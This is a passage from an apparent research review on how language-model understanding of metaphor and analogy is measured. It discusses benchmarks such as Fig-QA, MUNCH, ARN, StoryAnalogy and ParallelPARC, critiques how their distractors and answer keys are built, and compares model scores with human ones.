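A model that chooses the first option has avoided "cold", which "snow" suggests, but it may only have chosen the most likely description of a receptionist. To check, the tester can delete "snow fence" from the question and see whether the model's answer changes. *Psychologically-informed chain-of-thought prompts for metaphor understanding in large language models* (Prystawski et al., 2022) uses options like the last two for 280 metaphors. For "A bagpipe is a newborn baby", one option was that a bagpipe is a musical instrument, which is true but irrelevant, and another was that bagpipes are quiet, which is the opposite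 of the right reading.

The tester could instead show the model one paraphrase at a time and ask whether it is correct. The model should accept "The receptionist takes the force out of complaints". It should reject "The receptionist keeps everyone away from the director", because a snow fence lets the wind through. A model that accepts both is probably reading "fence" as an ordinary barrier.

A free explanation gives the model no options to eliminate, but the answer can be vague. "The receptionist protects the director" is true, but the word "fence" is enough to suggest it. A more complete answer describes how the parts correspond: complaints reach the receptionist, lose momentum and pile up at the front desk. If the model leaves out one of these points, the tester has to ask about it, since a short answer may omit things the model could have explained.

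The most revealing test is to ask the model for a further inference. For example, if the receptionist is like a snow fence, what should happen to the complaints when the office moves the receptionist's desk right beside the director's door? A snow fence too close to a road drops its drift on the road, so the complaints should now pile up on the director. Common sense suggests instead that a receptionist at the door would guard the director better.

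This question needs two controls. The tester should ask it without the metaphor, to learn the model's default answer, and should ask separately what happens when a snow fence stands beside a road. If the model answers the snow fence question correctly and changes its default answer only when the prompt includes the metaphor, it has applied a fact about the source to the target. Donvito and Lieto treat this kind of inference as what separates analogy from mere comparison. A model could still get one item right by luck, so a real test would need many items.

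### Surface features in multiple-choice tests

Fig-QA (2022) is the best-known test of choosing a metaphor's interpretation. Crowdworkers wrote its metaphors in pairs with opposite meanings, such as "The computer is a race car" and "The computer is a turtle", and the solver picks one of two literal readings. People scored 94%, while GPT-3 scored 68% without any solved examples in the prompt. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 91% under the same condition, according to *Large Language Model Displays Emergent Ability to Interpret Novel Literary Metaphors* (Ichien, Stamenković and Holyoak, 2023). However, many of the metaphors convey a single attribute, so a solver who knows that turtles are slow can interpret "The computer is a turtle" without matching any relations.

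Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025), in *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, tested seven openly available models on Fig-QA and four similar datasets. Each item has two sentences, and the model must decide whether the second follows from the first. For example, "She remembers everything, no matter how insignificant" follows from "Her mind is a steel trap". Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri then had another model, Command R+, rewrite the metaphors literally, and ran the test again. They also measured how much the two sentences in each item differed, by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. These are the results for their best model, Qwen2.5-72B:

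| Dataset | Accuracy, metaphor | Accuracy, literal | Character changes, metaphor | Character changes, literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative-NLI | 95.4% | 88.6% | 6 | 24 |
| IMPLI | 95.0% | 87.6% | 12 | 35 |
| Meta4XNLI | 90.5% | 88.6% | 101 | 108 |
| FLUTE | 87.5% | 86.7% | 24 | 37 |
| Fig-QA | 85.2% | 80.6% | 27 | 36 |

The model did better on the metaphors than on the literal versions, which would be surprising if metaphor were the main difficulty. Accuracy fell most on Figurative-NLI and IMPLI, where the rewriting also reduced the overlap between the sentences most. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri conclude that overlap and sentence length affect performance more than metaphor does, and that surface features, examples in the prompt and linguistic knowledge together explain any apparent understanding.

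Their evidence does not support such a strong conclusion. Command R+ often rewrote sentences badly. It replaced the steel trap with a "very sharp" mind, which is another metaphor, and Chanel's "muse" with a model, so the second sentence, "She was Chanel's muse", no longer followed. When a rewrite changes the correct answer but the answer key stays the same, a language model loses points for answering correctly. Word overlap between the two sentences also doesn't reveal the answer. One FLUTE item pairs "Came the Spring with all its blunder" with the same line ending in "splendor". The sentences are almost identical, but the second does not follow from the first, and the model answered correctly.

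A more basic problem is that some items repeat the key word. In the original Chanel example, "muse" appears in both sentences, so a model can answer correctly without knowing what the word means. A good score on such items is weak evidence of whether the model understands metaphor.

### The Metaphor Understanding Challenge

The Metaphor Understanding Challenge (MUNCH), which Xiaoyu Tong and colleagues released in 2024, tests how well models paraphrase metaphors in ordinary text. It contains over 10,000 paraphrases of sentences from news, fiction, academic writing and conversation. Each paraphrase replaces one metaphorical word with a literal one. About 1,500 items also include unsuitable paraphrases, to catch models that choose a replacement only because it resembles the original word. Tong and colleagues tested LLaMA and GPT-3.5 and found the task hard for both.

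*Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer but small Qwen3 models on MUNCH. The largest, with 8 billion parameters, scored between 53% and 57% on the three multiple-choice versions. When it had to write its own replacements, it produced 47% of the expected answers. These results don't show how well the strongest current models would do. On the version that asks about single words, the smallest model scored 61% and the largest 55%, which is surprising if that version measures understanding.

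Deshpande and colleagues also trained the models on Codenames, a game in which a player gives a one-word clue that links several words. Afterwards the largest model scored higher on all four versions of MUNCH, though by less than two points. Practice in word association may help with the test. But Deshpande and colleagues did not separate the effect of the game from that of the training method, and gains this small could have other causes.

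Many MUNCH items require little mapping between domains. For example, one item gives "petitioned" as the literal replacement for "appealed" in "The council appealed by case stated". Dictionaries give the legal sense of "appeal", so a solver only needs to know a synonym.

*Probing Semantic Alignment, Lexical Invariance, and Syntactic Influence in LLM Metaphor Processing* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much models rely on the surrounding sentence when they interpret a metaphorical word. It asked seven models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, for twenty literal replacements for each word, once with its sentence and once without. An item scored 1 if the two lists shared a word. Otherwise, its score was the highest embedding similarity between a word on one list and a word on the other. Average scores ranged from .73 to .82. Even among the more novel metaphors, DeepSeek-R1's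 lists shared a word more than half the time.

So models can often find a plausible replacement from the word alone. But the measure is generous, because one shared word among twenty gets the full score even if the model ranks it first on one list and last on the other. Ye and colleagues also warn that a model may use the sentence and still produce the same words. A stricter test would compare only the model's first choices, on items where the sentence requires an unusual word.

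The researchers also asked the models whether the sentences contained metaphors. GPT-4 detected 35% of the metaphors in the original sentences, but 44% when the researchers replaced the metaphorical word with a related word of the wrong part of speech, as in "The council complainant by case stated". All seven models detected more metaphors after this change. This suggests that they rely partly on odd wording to detect metaphors, so detection scores are a poor guide to understanding.

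### Literary metaphors

Ichien and colleagues looked for good metaphors that were unlikely to be discussed in GPT-4's training data. They took 55 from nineteenth- and twentieth-century Serbian poems, had them translated into English, and put each in the form "X is Y". Two examples are "A cemetery is a sad theatre" and "A waterfall is a wild, unbridled horse".

The researchers checked in several ways whether the metaphors were new to GPT-4. It could not quote any of them from an earlier paper about them. It responded that it could analyse 14 of the 65 source poems, but it failed to fill in the missing lines of any of the 14. However, a web search found 19 of the 55 English translations in texts from before 2022. Both GPT-4 and the human participants did better on these 19, but GPT-4's lead was no larger than on the others. Memorisation is therefore an unlikely explanation for the lead, though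 a model can also learn from a text that it cannot recite.

The human participants were 39 psychology students in California. Both they and GPT-4 were asked to interpret each "expression", with no mention of metaphor. Ichien and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a single short sentence so that its answers would not stand out by their length. Three raters, who did not know that an AI was involved, scored each answer from 0 to 2. GPT-4's average was higher than every student's, although the overall difference only just reached statistical significance (p = .045). The students took part for course credit, so some may not have tried very hard.

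Half of the metaphors each student saw were reversed, as in "A sad theatre is a cemetery", and GPT-4 interpreted every metaphor both ways. Students read a reversed metaphor as if it were the right way round 50% of the time and GPT-4 did so 56% of the time, mostly for the same metaphors (a correlation of .79). Ichien and colleagues see this as sensitivity to what a cooperative speaker probably meant. A solver that ignored word order would also restore the original meaning, but it would do so nearly every time, and GPT-4 often gave a different reading. It read "A cemetery is a sad theatre" as describing a stage where mourners commemorate the final acts of life, and the reversed version as describing a once lively theatre that had become desolate.

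The last part of the study used eight poems that were unpublished or too recent for GPT-4's training data. The poet Koon Woon graded its interpretations without knowing where they came from, and rated seven "excellent" and one "good". Woon had written three of the poems, so he knew what they were meant to convey. He praised the accuracy but found the writing formulaic, and guessed that the critic might be a computer program.

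These results are from 2023. Donvito and Lieto knew of no systematic assessment of analogy and metaphor in more recent models such as GPT 5.2, so nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with them.

### Scoring interpretations

A good metaphor can have several valid readings. "Science is a glacier" may mean that science is slow and steady, that it is hard to stop, or that it reshapes whatever it passes over. A tester whose answer key has only one of these would penalise good answers. Human raters can recognise readings that the tester didn't foresee, but they don't always agree, and they may give credit for good prose rather than for understanding.

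Ichien and colleagues' raters gave 2 points if an answer attributed properties of the source to the target and described the target aptly. That is a reasonable definition of a good interpretation, but an answer can earn full marks with one well-chosen property. Boisson and colleagues quote a fluent explanation from GPT-3.5 that omits part of a metaphor. The poet Roger McGough compares fascists posing as humanitarians to cannibals on a health kick who eat only vegetarians. The explanation correctly identifies the hypocrisy but leaves out whom the vegetarians stand for.

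Rating a metaphor and its explanation separately may not help much. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), evaluators rated from 0 to 100 how fitting a metaphor was and how well its explanation captured why it worked. The two ratings had a combined reliability of .87, which corresponds to a correlation of about .77. A fitting metaphor may make its explanation look better, or a good explanation may make the metaphor seem more fitting, but the ratings alone don't show which.

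Ye and colleagues tried to score interpretations automatically. They placed a plane in embedding space through three reference sentences and measured how far the model's interpretation lay from it. For example, "The monks had the honor of a lawyer" is a sarcastic way of calling the monks dishonourable. One model took it to mean that they had the privilege of legal representation, and this interpretation lay far from the plane. In a small check, one student rated interpretations from 0 to 2. Those closest to the plane averaged 1.96, and those farthest away averaged 0.84.

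This method has a serious flaw. Two of the three reference sentences have opposite meanings, in this case that the monks were honourable and that they were not. Both lie exactly on the plane, so a model that answered with the wrong one would get a perfect score.

A checklist of correspondences suits a test of mapping better. For the snow fence, raters could ignore style and give one point each for the complaints that get through, the loss of force and the pile at the front desk. They should still accept an unlisted correspondence if it fits the others. Testers increasingly use language models as raters, which saves time, but testers still have to define what earns a point.

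### Mapping or word meanings?

The case for mapping rests on metaphors that have no ready-made interpretation, such as one linking a sad theatre to a cemetery. To interpret that one, GPT-4 had to select the few things it had learned about theatres that also made sense for a cemetery. Swapping the two nouns often changed its interpretation, so it was not just reacting to the words as an unordered set. If Bowdle and Gentner are right that people understand novel metaphors by aligning the two sides, the simplest explanation for GPT-4's human-like answers may be that it does something similar.

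However, a solver can choose suitable properties without aligning anything. In 2000 the psychologist Walter Kintsch described a program that did this with word vectors. For "My lawyer is a shark", it looked among the words closest to "shark" for those also related to "lawyer", which favours viciousness over fins. Because the program treated the two nouns differently, it could also give different readings when they were swapped. A much larger model could do the same with far richer information about word meanings. Ye and colleagues' overlapping lists show that word meanings alone provide much of what a solver needs, at least for ordinary metaphors.

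This second explanation works well for metaphors that depend on one property, including the waterfall that is wild like a horse. It is less convincing when several parts have to fit together. "If you torture the data long enough, it will confess to anything" casts the researcher as a torturer, the data as a prisoner and a false conclusion as a confession. A solver could link torture with cruelty and confession with guilt and still miss the point that the pressure makes the result worthless. Boisson and colleagues left this metaphor out of their collection because it has too many parts for a four-term analogy. Having that many parts would make it useful here if it were not already famous.

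None of these studies systematically asked models for further inferences from new metaphors of this kind. Ichien and colleagues came closest, with a single follow-up question about one of the unpublished poems. The poem, by Holyoak himself, uses a skimming stone to reflect on life and mortality. They asked GPT-4 whether the speaker corresponds to the child or to the stone. It answered that the speaker begins as the child who watches and becomes the stone, which is what Holyoak had intended.

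## Setting relational structure against surface similarity in stories

The strongest control for surface similarity is to make it point to the wrong answer, as in the choice of whether the publisher or the borrowed saw matches the rose bush. Tests without this control can be too easy. *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on an older set of 18 story problems, embedding similarity alone picks the true analogy 78% of the time, while people score 84.7%.

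ARN, a benchmark of short stories that Sourati and colleagues released in 2023 and revised in 2024, applies the control to hundreds of items. Each item has a query story and two candidates, and the solver has to choose the candidate analogous to the query.

### Building the items from proverbs

The stories come from ePiC, a collection of 2,500 short narratives that crowdworkers wrote to illustrate 250 proverbs, ten for each. Sourati and colleagues count two stories as analogous if they illustrate the same proverb. They merged proverbs with the same meaning, which left 223.

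For surface similarity they used five elements of a story: its characters, the relationships between them, their actions, their goals and the location. They built the items as follows:

1. GPT-3.5 listed the five elements of every story. In a check of 100 stories, more than 94% of the listed elements were really there.
2. Sentence-BERT, a model that produces embeddings, turned each list into a vector. Two stories matched on an element if the cosine between their vectors reached a threshold, which the researchers set by hand.
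3. For each query, they chose a distractor that illustrated a different proverb but matched the query on some surface elements. A distractor with three or more matches counted as near, and one with fewer counted as far. This gave 254 near and 294 far distractors.
4. For the far analogy, they took the story with the same proverb whose embedding was farthest from the query's.
5. For the near analogy, GPT-3.5 wrote a new story with the same proverb and similar surface elements, and the researchers edited it.

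Each of the 548 query-distractor pairs appears once with a near analogy and once with a far one, making 1,096 items in four partitions. The hardest partition combines a far analogy with a near distractor.

In one item from that partition, Johnny has too many projects and deadlines, but he keeps working hard, and his boss rewards him with a raise. One candidate is about a woman in despair after a breakup. A friend persuades her to go to a party, where she meets someone new, and tomorrow is their second anniversary. The other is about a man who has worked hard for ten years and asks his boss for a raise. The boss refuses, and the man decides to slack off. In the answer key, the correct choice is the story about the woman.

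### Scores up to GPT-4

These are the percentages of correct answers without solved examples. Guessing would give 50%. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores don't describe current models.

| | Near analogy, far distractor | Near analogy, near distractor | Far analogy, far distractor | Far analogy, near distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.6 | 97.2 | 96.8 | 91.4 |
| GPT-4 | 94.0 | 92.5 | 57.1 | 29.1 |
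| GPT-3.5 | 88.1 | 81.3 | 50.4 | 21.7 |
| Llama-2 13B | 80.9 | 81.4 | 44.5 | 35.4 |
| UnifiedQA 11B | 60.7 | 61.2 | 54.8 | 74.6 |
| Sentence-BERT | 84.3 | 71.5 | 12.6 | 1.0 |

GPT-4 scored close to people when the right answer resembled the query, but when the distractor resembled the query, it chose the distractor 71% of the time. The human scores could be off by several points, because they come from two research assistants and only 30 items per partition. An error of that size is much too small to explain the gap between GPT-4 and people on far analogies.

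Sourati and colleagues explained in the prompt that stories can match in the high-level message they convey, and asked GPT-4 for the better match of that kind, so its errors were not simply due to misunderstanding the question. When they asked only for the more similar story, GPT-4's score in the hardest partition fell further, to 17.7%. Distractors that shared actions with the query misled it most.

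GPT-4's explanations were sometimes better than its choices. In one query, a bee pollinates a flower in the middle of the night instead of in the morning, and the flower wilts. The correct match is a story about a pastor who preaches for two hours at a football tournament, where nobody wants to listen. GPT-4 wrote that going against the expected order of things has bad consequences, which fits the pastor story well, but it then chose a story about a man who tries to win a princess with flattery.

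GPT-4 scored only 57.1% on far analogies with far distractors. Neither option is supposed to resemble the query, which would make the test fairer, but the distractor was usually still the more similar of the two. Sentence-BERT, which always picks the story with the closer embedding, scored 12.6%, and it would have scored about 50% if surface similarity were balanced.

### Estimating how often a solver follows structure

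The scores from the easiest and hardest partitions can be combined into a rough estimate. It doesn't come from Sourati and colleagues and is only an illustration. Suppose a solver follows relational structure with probability r and is then always right. Otherwise it goes by appearance, and picks the more similar story with probability s. Its accuracy in the two partitions is

easy = r + (1 − r)s

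hard = r + (1 − r)(1 − s).

Adding the two lines gives 1 + r, so

r = easy + hard − 1.

For GPT-4, r is .940 + .291 − 1 = .23, and for people it is .986 + .914 − 1 = .90. On these assumptions, GPT-4 followed structure on about a quarter of the items and people did so on nine tenths. A solver that always picks the more similar story, always picks the less similar one, or guesses gets an r of 0.

Sentence-BERT's result is .843 + .010 − 1 = −.15, which is impossible for a probability. The calculation assumes that appearance affects answers equally strongly in both partitions, and in ARN it doesn't. The researchers chose each far analogy because Sentence-BERT placed it farthest from the query, then tested Sentence-BERT on those analogies, so its 1% in the hardest partition was close to inevitable. They did not choose the near analogies by closest embedding, so appearance helps less in the easiest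 partition than it hurts in the hardest.

This lopsidedness probably makes the estimate for GPT-4 too low as well. If appearance affected GPT-4 as unevenly as it affected Sentence-BERT, r would be about .33 instead of .23. The same correction raises the figure for people only from .90 to .91. The gap between GPT-4 and people is therefore much larger than the error this flaw introduces.

The results for UnifiedQA, a model trained specifically to answer questions, are harder to explain. Its r is .35, higher than GPT-4's, but it did better in the hardest partition than in the easiest. To fit the formula, it would have to choose the less similar story whenever it wasn't choosing by structure. A smaller version scored only 44.4% in the hardest partition, so the result may be specific to this one model.

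### What solved examples changed

Sourati and colleagues also put two, four or six solved examples in the prompt. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 gained almost ten points on far analogies but lost much of their accuracy on near ones. GPT-4 changed little. Chain-of-thought examples, in which the model first stated the proverb behind each story and then chose, worked better. They raised the GPT models' scores on far analogies by up to 30 points over using no examples, and the loss on near analogies was smaller than with plain examples.

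The gain from chain of thought more likely came from having to state the messages than from examples that taught the models to avoid the similar-looking story. Learning to avoid that story would raise scores on far analogies and lower them on near ones, but GPT-3.5 showed this pattern even when every example had a near analogy as its answer, which should have taught it the opposite. The prompt had already told the models to compare the messages, but GPT-4 often seems not to have done so until it had to write them down.

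Even with this help, the best model's accuracy was only about halfway between guessing and human accuracy. Stating the proverb is the same as stating ARN's criterion for a right answer, so the gain shows that the models became better at finding a story's message, but not whether they also matched the parts of the two stories.

### A shared proverb is not a set of correspondences

Johnny's hard work earns him the raise. The woman in the matching story has given up, and goes to the party only because a friend talks her into it. Nothing she does corresponds to Johnny's effort, and nobody at the party corresponds to his boss. In both stories a bad time ends well, but two stories can share a theme even when their events and causes don't line up.

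Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism in *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives*. They found three patterns among ARN's correct answers. In the first, the two stories follow the same course of events. In the second, only the outcomes match. In the third, the stories are opposites that illustrate the same rule. For example, in one story a pastor preaches to others but neglects his own children, who grow up as unbelievers, and in the other a devout father takes his children to worship and passes on his faith. Only the first pattern is structure mapping in Gentner's sense. A solver that carefully aligned the events of the pastor's and the father's stories would have good reason to reject the match.

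Khojasteh and colleagues found that a small model, Qwen3-8B, gave both answers to an item of this kind. Given the full stories, it rejected the correct candidate as the opposite of the query. It chose that candidate when the same stories were presented as lists of events, citing their shared structure despite the opposite endings. This is evidence of inconsistent reasoning, as they argue, but the item also allows both answers.

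A solver can also find a story's message without comparing it with another story. *MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) tested this separately with 709 fables, each followed by five possible morals. Some of the wrong morals came from fables with similar characters. GPT-4o wrote others from the characters' traits alone, or from the opening of the story. Larger models did well, but even the best contradicted their own answers about 20% of the time when asked about the morals in a different form. Marcuzzo and colleagues suspect that models often match a moral to the events by theme. If so, a model could do the same with ARN's proverbs.

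ARN has a second weakness, which Sourati and colleagues acknowledge. Always picking the less similar story gives a very high score in the hardest partition. Reversing all of Sentence-BERT's choices would raise its score there from 1% to 99%. Across the whole benchmark, the reversed choices would be right 58% of the time, about the same as the average of all systems in the original study. The researchers reply that they presented each item separately, so a model had no chance to discover this strategy. That is a fair answer for tests without solved examples, but a model trained on such items could learn the strategy. A high score in the hardest partition would then mean little without a high score in the easiest one too.

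A tester could fix both problems by writing out the correspondences for each item and asking people to check them. In the rose bush analogy, the gardener matches the publisher, the cut branches match the dropped titles, and the better flowering matches the better sales. The tester should also pair every query with both kinds of distractor and mix the items, so that consistently favoring similar or dissimilar stories doesn't raise a model's score.

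### Other adversarial distractors

An adversarial distractor is a wrong option designed to catch solvers who use a particular shortcut. ARN's near distractors catch those who match characters, actions and settings. *StoryAnalogy* (Cheng, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) targets a narrower shortcut, matching nouns.

Cheng and colleagues collected 24,388 pairs of very short stories, most of them written by a language model. Crowdworkers rated each pair from 0 to 3 on how similar its entities were and, separately, on how similar its relations were. Cheng and colleagues then made multiple-choice questions from pairs with different entities but similar relations. Each question has three wrong options, two chosen at random and one with nouns similar to those in the source story. In one question's source story, rainwater breaks down rock and plants grow in it. The right answer is that salty water erodes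 metal and corals thrive on it. The wrong option with similar nouns is about plant roots and acids breaking up rock.

People answered 85.7% of the questions correctly. In 2023, ChatGPT chose the right answer 32% of the time, the hard distractor 60% and a random option 8%. Its accuracy was only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, but it rarely chose the random options and usually chose matching nouns over matching relations. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 34% to 44% when the question explained analogy in terms of structure mapping.

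These questions are also flawed because the right answer often copies the grammar of the source. Khojasteh and colleagues give the example of a judge who "made a sentence for the crime" and a doctor who "made a diagnosis of the disease". In a preliminary experiment, they turned the stories into graphs of who does what to whom and picked the option whose graph was most similar to the source's. This got about 60% right, more than any language model in the original study. A tester can avoid this by rewording the right answer with sentence structures that differ from the source's.

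In *ParallelPARC*, Sultan, Bitton and colleagues (2024) took the opposite approach, using distractors that keep the words of the right answer but change how its events are connected. They started with pairs of paragraphs about analogous scientific processes, such as how bats use echolocation and how submarines use sonar. GPT-4 then swapped two events in the second paragraph, one of which depends on the other. In the distractor, the submarine interprets the echo before it has sent out a sound. The objects and simple relations stay the same, but the causal order no longer matches the bats'.

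The solver saw two paragraphs at a time and had to decide whether they were analogous. The table gives the percentage of correct judgments.

| | Analogies | Unrelated paragraphs | Distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 95.2 | 92.9 | 34.8 |
| GPT-4, with examples of its mistakes | 86.5 | 98.1 | 40.7 |
| People, no examples | 58 | 100 | 100 |
| People, with examples of their mistakes | 95 | 100 | 80 |

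GPT-4 accepted almost two thirds of the distractors as analogies. People at first rejected many real analogies, but a few corrections raised their overall score to 92.5%, while GPT-4's barely changed. The human figures come from small samples, and the 80% in the last row is eight distractors out of ten.

The scores for analogies and distractors have to be read together. A very small model in the same study rejected every distractor, but it also rejected every analogy, because it nearly always answered "no".

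The distractors may be too easy for people to reject. A submarine can't interpret an echo it hasn't received, so anyone who knows how sonar works can reject the paragraph without thinking about bats. A tester could check for this by showing the second paragraph alone and asking whether it makes sense. A better distractor would describe something that could really happen. For the rose bush, it could be a publisher whose best titles sell so well that it drops the other half of its list. The publisher still drops half its titles and the others still sell well, but the good sales cause the cut, whereas the gardener's cut causes the good flowering.

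### YARN: mapping the events one by one

None of these benchmarks asks the solver to show which parts of two stories correspond. YARN, the program that Khojasteh and colleagues built, produces such a list before it chooses an answer. It combines a language model, which reads the stories, with a mapping procedure in the tradition of the Structure-Mapping Engine:

1. **Events.** The language model splits each story into short phrases with one event each, such as "Johnny had too many projects" and "Johnny's boss offered a raise".
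2. **Abstractions.** The model describes the events in more general terms, at up to four levels. Johnny's projects become "tasks workload" (the general concept), "struggle" (whether the event is good or bad for him, and whether it is a state, an action or an outcome) and "main event" (its place in the plot). At the fourth level, the model gives one label to all the events in the same part of the plot, such as "work overload".
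3. **Pair scores.** YARN takes two events from one story, a and b, and tries matching them with two from the other, x and y. The score is the average similarity of their embeddings, ½[cos(a, x) + cos(b, y)]. The embeddings can represent either the original phrases or the abstractions. If YARN also uses the labels for good and bad or for place in the plot, their similarity enters the average too.
4. **One-to-one mapping.** YARN starts with a high-scoring match and works down the list, adding every match that doesn't give an event a second partner. It repeats this from two or three starting points and keeps the mapping with the highest total. The candidate story with the higher total is its answer.

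In Johnny's case, the phrases "tasks workload" and "relationship loss" have almost nothing in common, but step 2 lets YARN match them because both are struggles and both are the main event.

The scoring formula relies heavily on the abstractions because it compares a with x and b with y, but never the relation between a and b with the relation between x and y. Turney's 2008 program did compare those relations. YARN can account for causes only if the language model has already included them in the labels, and Khojasteh and colleagues found that the models often got causal roles wrong. The formula also adds up the matches, so a candidate with more events may score higher just because it has more of them.

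They tested YARN with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with about 8 billion parameters. For comparison, they gave the same models the lists of events and asked them to map the events and choose a story themselves. Guessing would score .25 on StoryAnalogy and .50 on ARN.

| | StoryAnalogy | ARN, near analogies | ARN, far analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone, answer only | .37 | .52 | .52 |
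| Qwen3-8B alone, chain of thought | .41 | .79 | .42 |
| YARN with Qwen3-8B, no abstraction | .17 | .67 | .24 |
| YARN with Qwen3-8B, concepts | .41 | .67 | .46 |
| YARN with Qwen3-8B, concepts and good/bad labels | .46 | .63 | .47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B alone, answer only | .23 | .76 | .42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B alone, chain of thought | .28 | .75 | .41 |
| YARN with Llama-3.1-8B, concepts | .42 | .64 | .46 |

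Without abstraction, YARN matched events by their wording and chose the distractor for most far analogies. Adding abstraction roughly doubled its score on them to .47, which is still slightly worse than guessing.

Chain of thought appears to have hurt Qwen3-8B on far analogies, where its score fell from .52 to .42. But its score on near analogies rose from .52 to .79, so its overall accuracy went up from .52 to about .61. The far score alone would suggest that reasoning had made the model worse at the whole task. The two scores of .52 suggest that the model was mostly guessing without chain of thought. When it wrote out its reasoning, it chose largely by surface similarity.

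Khojasteh and colleagues also compared instructions. On near analogies, Qwen3-8B scored .88 when asked which story had the same high-level message, but .52 when asked to map the events. They conclude that finding a message is not the same as analogical reasoning, and that models may do it with learned shortcuts. The conclusion is reasonable, but a small model that has to map two whole stories and reply with a single number can't work through the mapping before it answers. With chain of thought it scored .79, so much of the drop came from the answer format.

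YARN's most telling result comes from the highest level of abstraction, where the language model reduces each story to a single phrase. At this level, YARN scored above chance in all four of ARN's partitions with Qwen3-8B, and also with Llama-3.1-8B when that model compared the phrases using chain of thought. It did not do so with either model at the lower levels of abstraction. A single phrase contains no events to map, so YARN did best on ARN's hardest items when it was not using correspondences between events. This supports the criticism that ARN mainly tests whether a solver recognises a theme.

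### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published scores for a current frontier model on ARN's four partitions, so r cannot be calculated for one. McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) report the closest results in *When Models Know More Than They Say*. They tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on ARN's stories in a different format, after removing badly written stories, which left 872. For each query, the model scored 20 candidates from 0 to 10 by how well they paralleled it. The right answers included near and far analogies, and the wrong ones included near and far distractors. McGovern and colleagues chose this format because they had found the usual choice between two stories "trivially solvable" in preliminary experiments.

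The metric is mean average precision, which measures how close to the top of the list a model puts the right answers. For each right answer, it takes the share of right answers among the stories ranked up to and including it, then averages these shares. If a list has right answers in first, second and fifth place, the result is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/5) / 3 = .87. A perfect ranking scores 1.

| | Mean average precision | Right story scored above wrong story |
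|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | .82 | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | .82 | 89% |
| Llama 3 8B | .35 | 45% |

The last column is the nearest equivalent to ARN's original test, because it compares one right story with one wrong story at a time. GPT-4 averaged 68% across ARN's partitions, so the newer models are probably much better. The comparison is not exact, because the format and stories have changed. Small models such as Llama 3 8B, whose internal representations McGovern and colleagues also examined, did no better than guessing. YARN's results with 8-billion-parameter models are therefore a poor guide to what the best models can do.

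A model could average 89% and still do poorly on far analogies with near distractors. Suppose these made up a quarter of the comparisons, roughly their share of ARN. If GPT-5.2 got everything else right, it could have scored as low as about 57% on them and still reached its average. That would be almost twice GPT-4's 29%, but far below the human 91%. If they made up a smaller share, its score on them could be lower still. Publishing the four scores separately would show whether GPT-5.2 has this weakness. The models may also have seen ARN in training, since its stories have been public for years.

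*SemEval-2026 Task 4* (Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues, 2026) tested competing research teams' systems on new combinations of stories. Each item had three plot summaries from Wikipedia, and the system had to decide which of the other two was more similar to the first as a narrative. To keep surface similarity from giving away the answer, the organisers chose candidates using an embedding model's rating of story similarity minus part of the ordinary sentence similarity. The best of 44 systems, which took a majority vote over several answers from a language model, got 78% right. The organisers estimate that a single human annotator would do equally well.

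That 78% is weak evidence of how well language models compare stories in general. In early trials, models did so well without examples that the organisers kept only the items on which two commercial models disagreed. When two models disagree about a choice between two options, exactly one is right, so those two models average 50% on the kept items however good they are.

People also found these items hard to judge, with agreement of .33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Hatzel and colleagues asked what had significantly contributed to each decision, annotators ticked the abstract theme 98.6% of the time and the course of events 69.5%. So people, too, rely heavily on theme when they compare whole stories, and human agreement with an answer key doesn't prove that the key measures structure mapping.

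## Checking that success survives changes of order, wording and material

A solver that maps relations should pick the same story whether it comes first or second, and even if its wording changes. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether language models can do this.

The disagreement began with *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022; final version 2023), which made a broad claim about GPT-3 based on comparing it with people on four kinds of problem. GPT-3 worked zero-shot, with no solved examples in the prompt. Webb and colleagues called its ability "emergent" because nobody had trained it specifically for these tasks.

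| Task | Example | GPT-3 compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Digit matrices | Rows 3 5 7, then 1 3 5, then 5 7 and a blank (answer: 9) | Better on every type of problem |
| Letter strings | If abcd changes to abce, what does ijkl change to? (ijkm) | Better overall |
| Four-term analogies | Love is to hate as rich is to poor or wealthy? | As good or better on three of four datasets |
| Stories | Which of two stories is the better analogy to a third? | Worse |

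Webb and colleagues invented the digit matrices for the study, so GPT-3 could not have seen them before. The stories are the closest of the four tasks to an analogy between distant domains, and GPT-3 did worst on them.

### Eighteen stories with matching or altered causes

The story problems come from a 1993 experiment by Gentner and two colleagues. In one of them, a hunter with featherless arrows shoots at a hawk named Karla and misses. Karla realises that he wants her feathers and gives him some, and the grateful hunter promises never to shoot at a hawk again. The solver then compares two stories about Zerdia, a small country that makes the world's smartest computers:

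- **Right story.** A neighbouring country, Gagrach, attacks Zerdia, but its missiles miss. Zerdia offers to sell it some computers, and Gagrach promises never to attack again.
- **Wrong story.** Zerdia sells Gagrach a computer in return for a promise not to attack. Gagrach attacks anyway, and Zerdian computers guide its missiles.

The two stories have the same characters and much the same events, so matching hawks with countries doesn't help choose between them. They differ in what causes what. In the right story the computers end the hostility, as Karla's feathers do, and in the wrong one they make the attack succeed. In ARN's hardest items, by contrast, the wrong story looks more like the source than the right one does.

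Each problem also has a near version, in which an eagle and a sportsman act out the same two plots. Webb and colleagues gave GPT-3 all 18 problems in both versions and both answer orders, for a total of 72 comparisons. The model could also answer that the two stories were equally analogous.

GPT-3 did better than chance on the near versions (p = .0039) but not clearly so on the far ones (p = .065). These p-values correspond to 27 and 24 right answers out of 36. The 54 students did better, and 15 of them made no mistakes. In a first trial, the newly released GPT-4 got nearly all the near versions and 27 of the 36 far ones right.

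### The order of the answers

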